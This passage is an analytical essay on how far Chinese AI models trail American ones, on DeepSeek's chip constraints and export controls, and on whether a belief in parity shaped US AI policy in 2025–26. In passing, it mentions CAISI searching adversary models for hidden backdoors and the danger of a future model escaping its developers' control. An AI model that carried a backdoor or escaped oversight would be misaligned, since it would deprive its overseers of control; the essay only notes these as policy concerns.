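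Epoch's index is a better guide to that month. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The average lag is seven months. The shortest was four months, and the longest was 14, before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024.

R1 scored 139.3 on the index, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) and o1 (142.7). When R1 appeared, o1-mini was about four months old and o1 about one month old. Epoch never found a lag below four months, so the four-month figure is the one that fits its method. DeepSeek's May update of R1 scored 141.8, within a point of o1. OpenAI's o3, announced a month before R1, scored 147. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, R1 was more than six months of progress behind o3.

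So China had not caught up in January 2025. A reasonable estimate of its lag was about four months, within the three to six months Sacks gave that week. UK AISI's estimate of six to ten months suggests that China lagged further in hacking, but UK AISI kept those results internal until July 2026. CAISI's eight-month estimate, from May 2026, is for a much later model.

The lag then grew, so anyone who expected R1's successors to close it within the year was wrong. In late 2025 Epoch reported that no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. By the time Trump approved H200 sales and signed the order against state AI laws in December, officials could also consult CAISI's September study.

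### Estimates from the second half of 2026

Kimi K3 reopened the question of how far China trailed the US. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report on it "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that K3 had overturned the usual view that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Some test results supported his view. Axios reported that K3 beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages and other parts of software that users see.

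In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measured K3's lag on two indexes. K3 was about one and a half months behind on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and, in early results, between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 is good at. Epoch instead estimates from the data how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks included none on hacking, biology or chemistry, and even on that list K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12.

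Later estimates varied. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a four-month estimate by Mozilla. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

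The estimates in months look less chaotic when they are sorted by model and field.

| Chinese model | Evaluator | What was measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 4 |
| Open models, January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Best model in late 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 8 |
| V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | General ability | About 8 |
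| V4 Pro, April 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking, short tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | General ability | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | General ability, Epoch's index | 4 to 5 |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The lag rises and falls with each release instead of shrinking steadily. American developers also kept improving their models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, above the earlier trend. Fable 5 had scored about 160 in June, so Anthropic gained in five months what the leading models had typically gained in a year.

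### Whether six to eight months is a large lead

A lag in months measures the time since American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. For most security decisions, officials need to know how long China will take to match today's American models, which can be much longer. Scaling01 estimated that K3 was about five months behind, but that Chinese models would take until March 2027 to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026. This 11-month estimate has a plausible range of about 9 to 14 months and assumes that past trends continue.

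When the leader makes a sudden jump, the gap in capability widens immediately, but the gap in time, measured from when the follower's present level was the best in the world, does not. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been only four months behind closed ones on average since January. Yet the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI some eight months. Officials would get quite different impressions from the same data depending on which figure they heard.

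Release dates can also understate a lead. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but there is little public evidence about how long they do so.

Whether six or eight months matters depends on what the models are used for. According to scaling01, the length of software task that AI can complete half the time has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a country eight months behind would have models that can handle tasks only a quarter as long. If an American model could do a job that takes a person two days, a Chinese model could do one that takes half a day. That is a serious difference for a military planner or a company automating its own research. It would become decisive if the better models also sped up the development of their successors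 and so widened the lead.

The same lag matters little in commerce. The House Homeland Security Committee compared Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which spread through American networks because of its low price and "performance that is good enough". A company that uses a model to summarise support cases gains little if the model can also write browser exploits, and it may not notice that its model is half a year old.

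Once an American company has a model that is dangerously good at hacking, UK AISI expects that an open model without working safeguards may follow some months later. People who defend computer systems and have early access to the American model can use that lag to find and fix flaws. Four to seven months is enough for a well-run company to repair its most important systems, but probably too short for a hospital with old software and a small staff. Here, officials do more harm by overestimating the lag than by underestimating it, because they will think they have more time than they do.

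A lead also limits how long American developers could slow down without being overtaken. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that an eight-month lead may allow a delay of more than eight months, because Chinese progress might slow down too. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. If the American part is large, Chinese developers would slow down when American ones did, and the lead would last longer than eight months. If China could make most of its progress alone, its developers would keep catching up at full speed during a pause. The test scores cannot show which is the case, because a model gets the same score however its developer acquired the ability.

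## What DeepSeek's shortage of chips showed

Benchmark scores don't show how much compute a developer needed, so many people guessed when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Some took the model as proof that export controls had failed, since a company subject to them had come close to OpenAI's best public model, and they were partly right. Others concluded that compute no longer mattered much, since DeepSeek had apparently trained R1 for less than $6 million, but DeepSeek's own papers contradict this.

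### What the $5.6 million covered

The famous figure is what it would cost to rent the chips for one training run of V3, R1's base model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the run's 2.788 million chip-hours into 2.664 million for basic training on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer documents, and 5,000 for the last stage of training. A cluster of 2,048 H800s did the basic training in less than two months.

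The company's total spending was far larger. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on AI servers, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. That is almost 300 times the cost of the V3 run. The two figures measure different things, because a company uses the same servers for many experiments and for running its products. But the larger figure is the one that shows what it takes to build a company like DeepSeek.

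Some people doubted even the narrow figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tests it with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the compute it needs. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, so the compute needed depends on the 37 billion. A model that used all 671 billion for every token would need about 18 times as much compute to train on the same data. For V3 the formulas give about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

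The figure is believable because V3 followed the usual relationship between compute and training. If DeepSeek had found a way around that relationship, the formulas would have predicted a much higher number than DeepSeek reported.

DeepSeek still used much less computing power to train V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse after 30.84 million GPU-hours of training, 11 times as many as V3, on better chips. Like Amodei, CSIS saw the saving as part of a long-running trend. It cited an Epoch AI estimate that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year.

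### The chips High-Flyer already owned

High-Flyer trades shares using AI and had been collecting chips for years before it founded DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, said in 2023 that High-Flyer had gone from one chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the best AI chips available, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other companies in China owned that many A100s, all large technology firms.

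Washington first restricted these chips in October 2022. The rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of those limits. They did not realise that Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off faulty parts. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links and sold the result as the A800. The H800 needed only a minor redesign.

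Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. Over roughly that period, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though this includes some chips with little use in AI. While the weakened chips were on sale, there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling, because they were nearly as good as the banned ones.

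The table gives SemiAnalysis's estimate of what DeepSeek and High-Flyer owned in early 2025. It relied on anonymous industry sources.

| Nvidia chip | Estimated number | Legal to sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025, then by licence |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

On these figures, DeepSeek could have bought five sixths of its chips legally, so the claim that export controls had failed is partly right. The 2022 rules failed for a year, and DeepSeek trained V3 on the chips that got through. But R1 was a poor test of the 2023 rules, because they could not remove chips that Chinese companies already had. The effect of the 2023 rules would appear only when DeepSeek needed more and better chips than it had stockpiled.

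### Liang's complaint and the limits on service

In a 2024 interview, before R1, Liang said, "Money has never been the problem for us," and blamed the bans on advanced chips. His remark is stronger evidence than most executives' statements about chips, because a Chinese executive hoping to persuade Washington to lift the bans would do better to say that they weren't working.

In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped selling new credit to outside developers for almost three weeks because its servers were short of capacity. Ball had predicted this limit on how many people China could serve. A sudden rush of users can also overwhelm a company with plenty of chips, so those weeks alone are weak evidence of a chip shortage. DeepSeek ran short of capacity again with V4 more than a year later.

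### The failed runs on Huawei chips

On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met Chinese technology executives, including Liang. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi he was less worried than before about China's lack of advanced chips.

Six months later, Olcott and Wu (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek after R1 to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems, which were the main reason for R2's delay. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model for users). According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, DeepSeek had planned to launch R2 in May, but the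 team never completed a successful training run on Ascend chips, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

A chip can be good enough for inference but too unreliable for training. Answering a user takes a small group of chips a few seconds. A training run like V3's needs thousands of chips to exchange results continuously for weeks, and one fault can interrupt them all. A cluster of 2,048 chips has about one failure a day if each chip fails on average once in five years. If each fails once in six months, the cluster has about 11 failures a day and may spend much of its time restarting.

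Industry sources told the Financial Times that Chinese chips were behind Nvidia's in stability, the links between chips, and software. Yet in July Huawei had shown a server with 384 Ascend 910C chips and claimed that it beat Nvidia's equivalent on raw processing power, memory and bandwidth while using much more electricity. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported both the claim and the doubts about it. So an official who relied on Huawei's specifications could have believed in chip parity while DeepSeek's engineers were giving up on Huawei's chips.

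The account comes from three unnamed people, and the many articles that repeated it added little independent evidence. Even if all three were right, they described one company's attempt with one generation of chips over a few months. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the newspaper that Huawei was having "growing pains" and would catch up in time.

DeepSeek also kept preparing to use Chinese hardware. A week after the article, it released V3.1. *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) described the model as optimised for Chinese chips. DeepSeek said it had chosen the model's number format for domestic chips soon to be released. The 910C did not directly support that type of format.

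### What DeepSeek wrote about its own compute

DeepSeek's paper of December 2025 is better evidence than anonymous sources because the company published it under its own name. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) states that the gap between closed and open-source models "appears to be widening". The closed developers it cites are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the open ones are all Chinese, although the paper was not comparing countries.

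DeepSeek gave three reasons why open models trailed on complex tasks: an inefficient design for long texts, weakness at agent tasks, and "insufficient computational investment during the post-training phase", the stage after basic training in which a model practises reasoning and using tools. DeepSeek had raised its own post-training compute from about 0.2 percent of the amount used for basic training, in V3, to more than 10 percent. It reported that its models had kept improving as this budget grew, and it expected more compute to bring further gains.

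In the paper's conclusion, DeepSeek said that V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer arithmetic operations during training. It planned to fix this by "scaling up the pre-training compute", so it evidently still thought compute mattered. Blaming a shortage of compute is more comfortable than admitting to weaker research, but DeepSeek's results after it spent more on post-training support its explanation.

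In the same paper, DeepSeek also claimed parity with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro at reasoning. The claim was for Speciale, an experimental version of DeepSeek's model that was allowed to reason at greater length. The table shows each model's score and, in brackets, the thousands of tokens it wrote per problem.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.0 Pro | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, contest mathematics (%) | 95.0 (15) | 93.1 (16) | 96.0 (23) |
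| Codeforces, contest programming (rating) | 2708 (22) | 2386 (42) | 2701 (77) |
| GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science (%) | 91.9 (8) | 82.4 (7) | 85.7 (16) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions (%) | 37.7 (15) | 25.1 (21) | 30.6 (35) |

On a programming benchmark, Speciale equalled Gemini but used three and a half times as many tokens. Tokens are only a rough guide to compute, because some models need more compute per token than others. Still, DeepSeek said that to reduce running costs and delays, it had limited the length of the standard V3.2's reasoning. It could match Google on this benchmark but did not think it sensible to offer that performance in its standard model.

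*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) put the company's lag in reasoning at "approximately 3 to 6 months", somewhat less than CAISI's estimate of eight months for the model overall. DeepSeek's training compute had grown slowly. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, its pretraining took about three times as much compute as V3's had 16 months earlier. CSIS cited an Epoch AI estimate that AI's computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year, or nearly eightfold over 16 months. The comparison is rough because the rule ignores post-training and some of the work of handling long texts.

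DeepSeek was most direct about its shortage when it set V4's prices. It charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for the smaller Flash version, and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. It expected Pro's price to fall sharply in the second half of 2026, when Huawei would ship its Ascend 950 systems in quantity. But DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount on Pro permanent in May, before those shipments. So either the shortage eased earlier than DeepSeek expected or it had never fully explained the price.

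It is unclear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors. The South China Morning Post wrote at about the same time that the best Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. In the V4 report, DeepSeek described testing one technique on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, which is much easier than training a whole model. If Fortune is right, Huawei had solved at least some of the problems of 2025 within a year.

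### Reports of banned chips

DeepSeek may have had better hardware than the H800s it named in its V3 report. SemiAnalysis's estimate includes 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China, and some Chinese news outlets reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s. CSIS pointed out that the company had a reason to hide any H100s, since disclosing them would mean admitting to a breach of American law.

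For V3 at least, there is good evidence that DeepSeek told the truth. The technology analyst Ben Thompson noted that many of V3's engineering tricks make sense only for chips with slow links, and the H800's links are slower than the H100's. This shows that DeepSeek had many H800s and designed V3 for them, but it doesn't rule out that the company had other chips too.

The accusations against Moonshot are more specific. On 22 July 2026, six days after the release of Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". These chips belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Washington bars Chinese companies from buying. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026),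 though Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Kratsios wrote "likely" and did not name K3 in that sentence, but headlines stated as fact that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned chips.

In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described financing records that Bloomberg had obtained. According to the records, Moonshot agreed in August to pay $64.8 million to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, another Blackwell product, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The servers' owner, which described itself as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sold alcohol. Moonshot disputed the documents and said it had no business relationship with the owner. Nvidia and the server maker, Super Micro, said they did not deal with the companies involved.

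Moonshot released K3 before August, so it cannot have trained the model under this contract. Bloomberg estimated that the contract price was about four and a half times the American rate. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips each, which would make 256 chips, an eighth as many as DeepSeek used for V3. If the documents are genuine, Moonshot could get around the controls, but only at great expense and for a small number of chips. But SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of banned chips into China in total.

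### How far efficiency can replace chips

Sceptics of the controls can point out that DeepSeek kept producing strong models despite its shortage of chips. After V3.1 and V3.2, it released V4 in April 2026 and improved versions in July and August, both with open weights (Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*).

The shortage may even have made DeepSeek better at engineering. In V3.2 it changed attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The computation this takes normally grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek added a first pass, which needs less computation, to pick out the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and the full comparison covers only those. Near the end of a 131,072-token text, that is one sixty-fourth of the earlier tokens. DeepSeek said that at a length of a million tokens, V4 Pro needed 27 percent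 of V3.2's computation per token and 10 percent of its memory for earlier text.

DeepSeek also found ways to work with slow links between chips. A chip can receive data for its next job while it works on the current one, so a slow link causes no delay as long as the computing takes longer than the transfer. In the V4 report, DeepSeek calculated that each gigabyte per second of link speed supports about 6.1 trillion operations per second. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs links of only about 163 gigabytes per second, and DeepSeek advised chipmakers that faster ones would bring "diminishing returns". The 2022 rules had limited link speed to hold Chinese developers back, but DeepSeek had largely worked around that limit.

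DeepSeek's efficient methods can make up for its shortage of chips only until rivals copy them, though. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and CSIS reported that American companies were already adapting them in early 2025. If one developer has ten times another's compute and both adopt a technique that halves the cost of training, the first still has ten times as much. American companies also tend to use such savings to train larger models.

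### What the shortage means for parity

DeepSeek's shortage of chips did not make R1 a worse model than its scores indicated, since only tests of the models could settle how good they were. People who dismissed model parity because DeepSeek was short of compute made the same mistake as those who dismissed the importance of compute because DeepSeek had a good model.

The shortage counts against the forecast, which many people drew from R1, that China would stay level with the US or pull ahead. Epoch AI's estimate of the Chinese lag rose from about four months in January 2025 to about eight late in the year, roughly when a shortage of compute would have begun to hurt. Other causes are possible, including faster progress by American developers. But DeepSeek named compute as one reason for the lag, even though it had a strong incentive to say that it was keeping up.

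The evidence against chip parity in 2025 is stronger, even allowing for the anonymous sources. DeepSeek had official encouragement to use Huawei's chips and help from Huawei's engineers, but it still reportedly went back to Nvidia's chips for training. The reports of smuggling support the same conclusion, because companies would be unlikely to pay several times the normal price for banned chips if equal Chinese ones were easy to get. Those reports also show that some chips get past the controls, so an official could reasonably use them to argue for stricter enforcement or for giving up on the controls, but not to argue that China no longer needs American chips.

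Trump's remark that China already had an equivalent of the H20 came three days before the Financial Times story. Both can be true, because companies mainly use the H20 for inference, and DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's chips for that. The H200 is a much better chip for training. In December 2025, the month Trump approved H200 sales to China, DeepSeek said publicly that it planned to train its next models with more compute.

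## Whether belief in parity weakened AI safety policy

During 2025 the Trump administration loosened federal oversight of AI and tried to stop the states from adding their own. Officials mentioned foreign rivals at nearly every step. Yet most of these policies had supporters before R1 appeared, and their defenders usually said the United States was ahead. Belief in Chinese parity may have caused a given decision, given officials an argument for something they already wanted, or played no part.

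### The revocation of Biden's order

President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their plans and their safety-test results. It also required federal agencies to write guardrails for their own use of AI, for instance in handling government benefits.

At an Iowa rally in December 2023, within two months of the order's signing, Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). Republicans repeated the promise to cancel the order in their July 2024 platform, complaining that it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", as Defense One (2024) reported.

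Trump had therefore committed to the revocation 13 months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have caused it. Neither the rally promise nor the platform's sentence about the order mentioned China. The phrase about innovation may reflect an older fear of falling behind, but the stated grievances were censorship and left-wing bias.

The order Trump signed on 23 January has the same themes. Fortune (2025) traced the order's phrase "human flourishing" to the campaign promise and linked its approach to Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI". Before the market crash of 27 January made R1 famous, Eric Gastfriend, who runs the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said Trump's top priority was "out-innovating the rest of the world" and called the order "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy.

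On the day of the crash, David Sacks cited R1 to defend a decision Trump had already made. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, he took the model's success as a sign of a close contest and said Trump had been "right to rescind the Biden EO". He added that he was confident in the United States, "but we can't be complacent", according to Meyer.

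Sacks's inference was also weak. R1 could show that a Chinese company was close to its American competitors, but not that Biden's order had slowed them. OpenAI released o1 and announced o3 while the order was in force, and the order gave the government no power to block either model.

### Vance in Paris

Three weeks after R1's release, Vice President JD Vance addressed an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the theme of an earlier summit. His best-known line was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times (2025)).

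In his Paris speech, Vance said that the United States "is the leader in AI" and had every component of the technology, from chip design to applications. If alarm about DeepSeek had shaped the speech, he might have been expected to warn instead that America's lead was slipping. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) also quotes him crediting this success to "an open regulatory environment". Chinese parity would have undermined that argument, because China would have caught up despite reviewing generative AI services before their public release.

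Vance's speech mainly targeted Europe. The Los Angeles Times article *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) presented it that way, and Vance's examples support that reading. He attacked the European Union's Digital Services Act for making companies police "so-called misinformation", and its privacy law for imposing legal costs on small firms. He also worried that restricting AI would protect dominant companies. Vance could have made these complaints about free speech and business costs even if DeepSeek had never existed.

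Vance alluded to China in his speech at the Paris summit. He said that "some authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI" for military, intelligence and propaganda purposes, and promised to block such efforts (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). This is an argument for guarding American technology, but it has no obvious bearing on whether American companies should test their models.

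Trump sounded even less alarmed. When a reporter asked him whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said no and called it "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project (2025).

### From safety institute to standards centre

On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Again, this was the complaint made in the 2024 campaign.

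The institute changed less in practice than Lutnick's language suggested. It had tested models by agreement with their developers and had no power to compel them, so there were few limits to lift. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and, according to the Department of Commerce, would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". FedScoop said the new name signalled a move away from safety but described the body's main role as "more or less the same". The new name could still affect what staff choose to work on, and a focus on demonstrable risks may leave out dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as a future model escaping its developers' control.

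Rivalry with China did shape CAISI's new remit. Lutnick told the institute to assess "adversary AI systems", look for hidden backdoors in them and report on "the state of international AI competition". He also told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These tasks added to the institute's work, and some of them produced the best official evidence that DeepSeek was behind. If the shock of R1 influenced the remit, it helped to correct the belief in parity that it had encouraged.

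### The Action Plan

Officials stressed the AI race most when they published the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. The plan begins with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, a line quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. In the preface, Trump wrote that "global competitors race to exploit these technologies" and that America had to keep "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. At the launch he named China, calling the contest with it "a fight that will define the 21st century" (DIGIT).

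The plan's section on regulation has a heading about removing "Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". According to TIME, the administration told agencies in the plan to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". It also threatened to limit AI-related federal funding for states whose laws it found too burdensome. It argued that companies must be free of red tape "to maintain global leadership in AI", which implies that the United States was already ahead.

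Trump commissioned the plan on 23 January, before the market reacted to R1, and had already told officials to look for obstacles left over from Biden's policy. The plan would therefore probably have been deregulatory anyway. But the emphasis shifted from sustaining American dominance, which Trump wrote of in January, to a race, which his officials were writing about by July. R1 is a plausible reason for the shift, though racing rhetoric was around the president from the start of his term. The day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", Transformer reported.

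The plan supported some safety work. It recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems, government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But it did not require companies to test anything before release. Evidence from 2023 and 2024 suggests that Trump would not have wanted such a requirement whatever DeepSeek had done.

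### The moratorium on state laws

Belief in parity most plausibly influenced the attempt to stop states from regulating AI. The best evidence comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, because he testified to Congress on the same proposal before and after R1's release.

Thierer (2024) told the Joint Economic Committee in June 2024 that "U.S. AI innovators are still in the lead". He asked for a "learning period moratorium" that would pause new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes and override burdensome state laws. He warned that if fear-based policies held back American AI, "then China wins".

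Thierer (2025) is a statement for an April 2025 House hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Thierer opened it under the heading "China Has Caught Up" and said that his "worst fears came true" when DeepSeek released R1. As further evidence, he listed new models from Alibaba and Tencent and an AI agent from the start-up Manus, all within two months. He asked for a moratorium on state AI proposals and warned lawmakers to avoid fear-based policies, "or else China wins".

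He had once thought China was behind America and now thought it was level, but his recommendation and even his closing line had hardly changed. The new estimate was too high, since R1 was about four months behind by Epoch AI's measure. But correcting it would not have changed what he asked for, because he had asked for the same thing when he thought America was ahead.

It is harder to know whether R1 changed the minds of Thierer's listeners. In February he had complained that no recent proposal in Congress dealt with the patchwork of state laws. On 3 April he argued for a moratorium on such laws before a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Thierer 2025, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, had just described China's rise in advanced computing as "an existential threat".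 The idea had been stuck for a year, but in May, a few months after R1's release, the committee put a ten-year moratorium into Trump's budget bill.

But the number of state bills also rose quickly that spring. Thierer counted well over 600 AI bills in February and almost 1,000 state and local proposals in April. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the DeepSeek hearing, said he wanted Congress to act because of these bills. He feared "50 different standards", as had happened with data privacy, and did not mention China in the remarks Thierer quoted. So a congressman worried only about conflicting state laws would also have had reason to act that spring.

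The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation" limiting AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, which supported it. Abiri records that supporters told Congress America could lose the AI race to China without the moratorium. The House passed it on 22 May as part of a package covering taxes, spending and much else, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought of AI.

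Ted Cruz championed the measure in the Senate. He had warned against "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia at a hearing in autumn 2016, more than eight years before R1 (Roll Call, 2026). A compromise cut the ban to five years but won too little support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *AI Regulation and Federalism*). Cruz voted with the majority after the compromise failed, so the count exaggerates how many senators disliked the idea.

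Even so, the China argument failed in the Senate when it should have been at its strongest. Six days earlier, at a hearing of the House select committee on China, a speaker had declared "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre, and had also said that the United States "currently leads" in AI talent, research and infrastructure (U.S. Congress (2025)). Domestic concerns swayed the Senate instead. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the opposition, said the moratorium could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025).

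Some supporters kept citing DeepSeek after the defeat. RealClearPolicy's *Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI* (2025) called the company a foreign threat "hiding in plain sight" and criticized Congress for letting the states keep legislating. The opinion piece still assumed that America was ahead, as its title shows.

### The December order

The administration kept looking for other ways to restrain the states. The funding threat in the Action Plan came three weeks after the Senate vote. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened some states' federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the immediate effect was mostly to pressure legislators.

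In the order, Trump wrote that global AI dominance required American companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", according to Fortune (2026). A month later, Sacks cited 1,200 different state AI laws and told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, "I worry that we could lose the AI race". His worry about the cost of complying with so many laws would apply whether the US led by two years or two months, though a short lead makes it more pressing.

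By December, CAISI's tests had given the administration good evidence against parity. Officials who wanted the order could not have relied on parity without contradicting Lutnick, and they didn't need to, because they could argue that America might lose in the future.

Sacks made a similar argument in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Sacks cited K3 to argue that such rules could give Chinese developers a chance to gain ground. Axios pointed out that American regulators cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights.

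### Two safety laws from the same year

If alarm about China had made AI regulation politically impossible, California and New York could not have passed the laws they did.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employee whistleblowers, and each violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

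New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, then signed it in December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office to oversee them. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

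A race critic can reply that both laws are weak. Neither makes a company pass a safety test before it releases a model, and Hochul's changes removed much of what the New York legislature had voted for. The China argument may have helped weaken them. But the best comparison is with SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Andreessen Horowitz's campaign said would let China take the lead. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, almost four months before R1, when most Americans in the debate thought their country was comfortably ahead. He signed the milder SB 53 exactly a year later, after the shock of R1.

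Two states run by Democrats show that a legislature could still regulate AI amid talk of a race with China, as long as the rules were modest. They are not a fair test of how R1 affected Republican officials in Washington.

### Explanations that do not need R1

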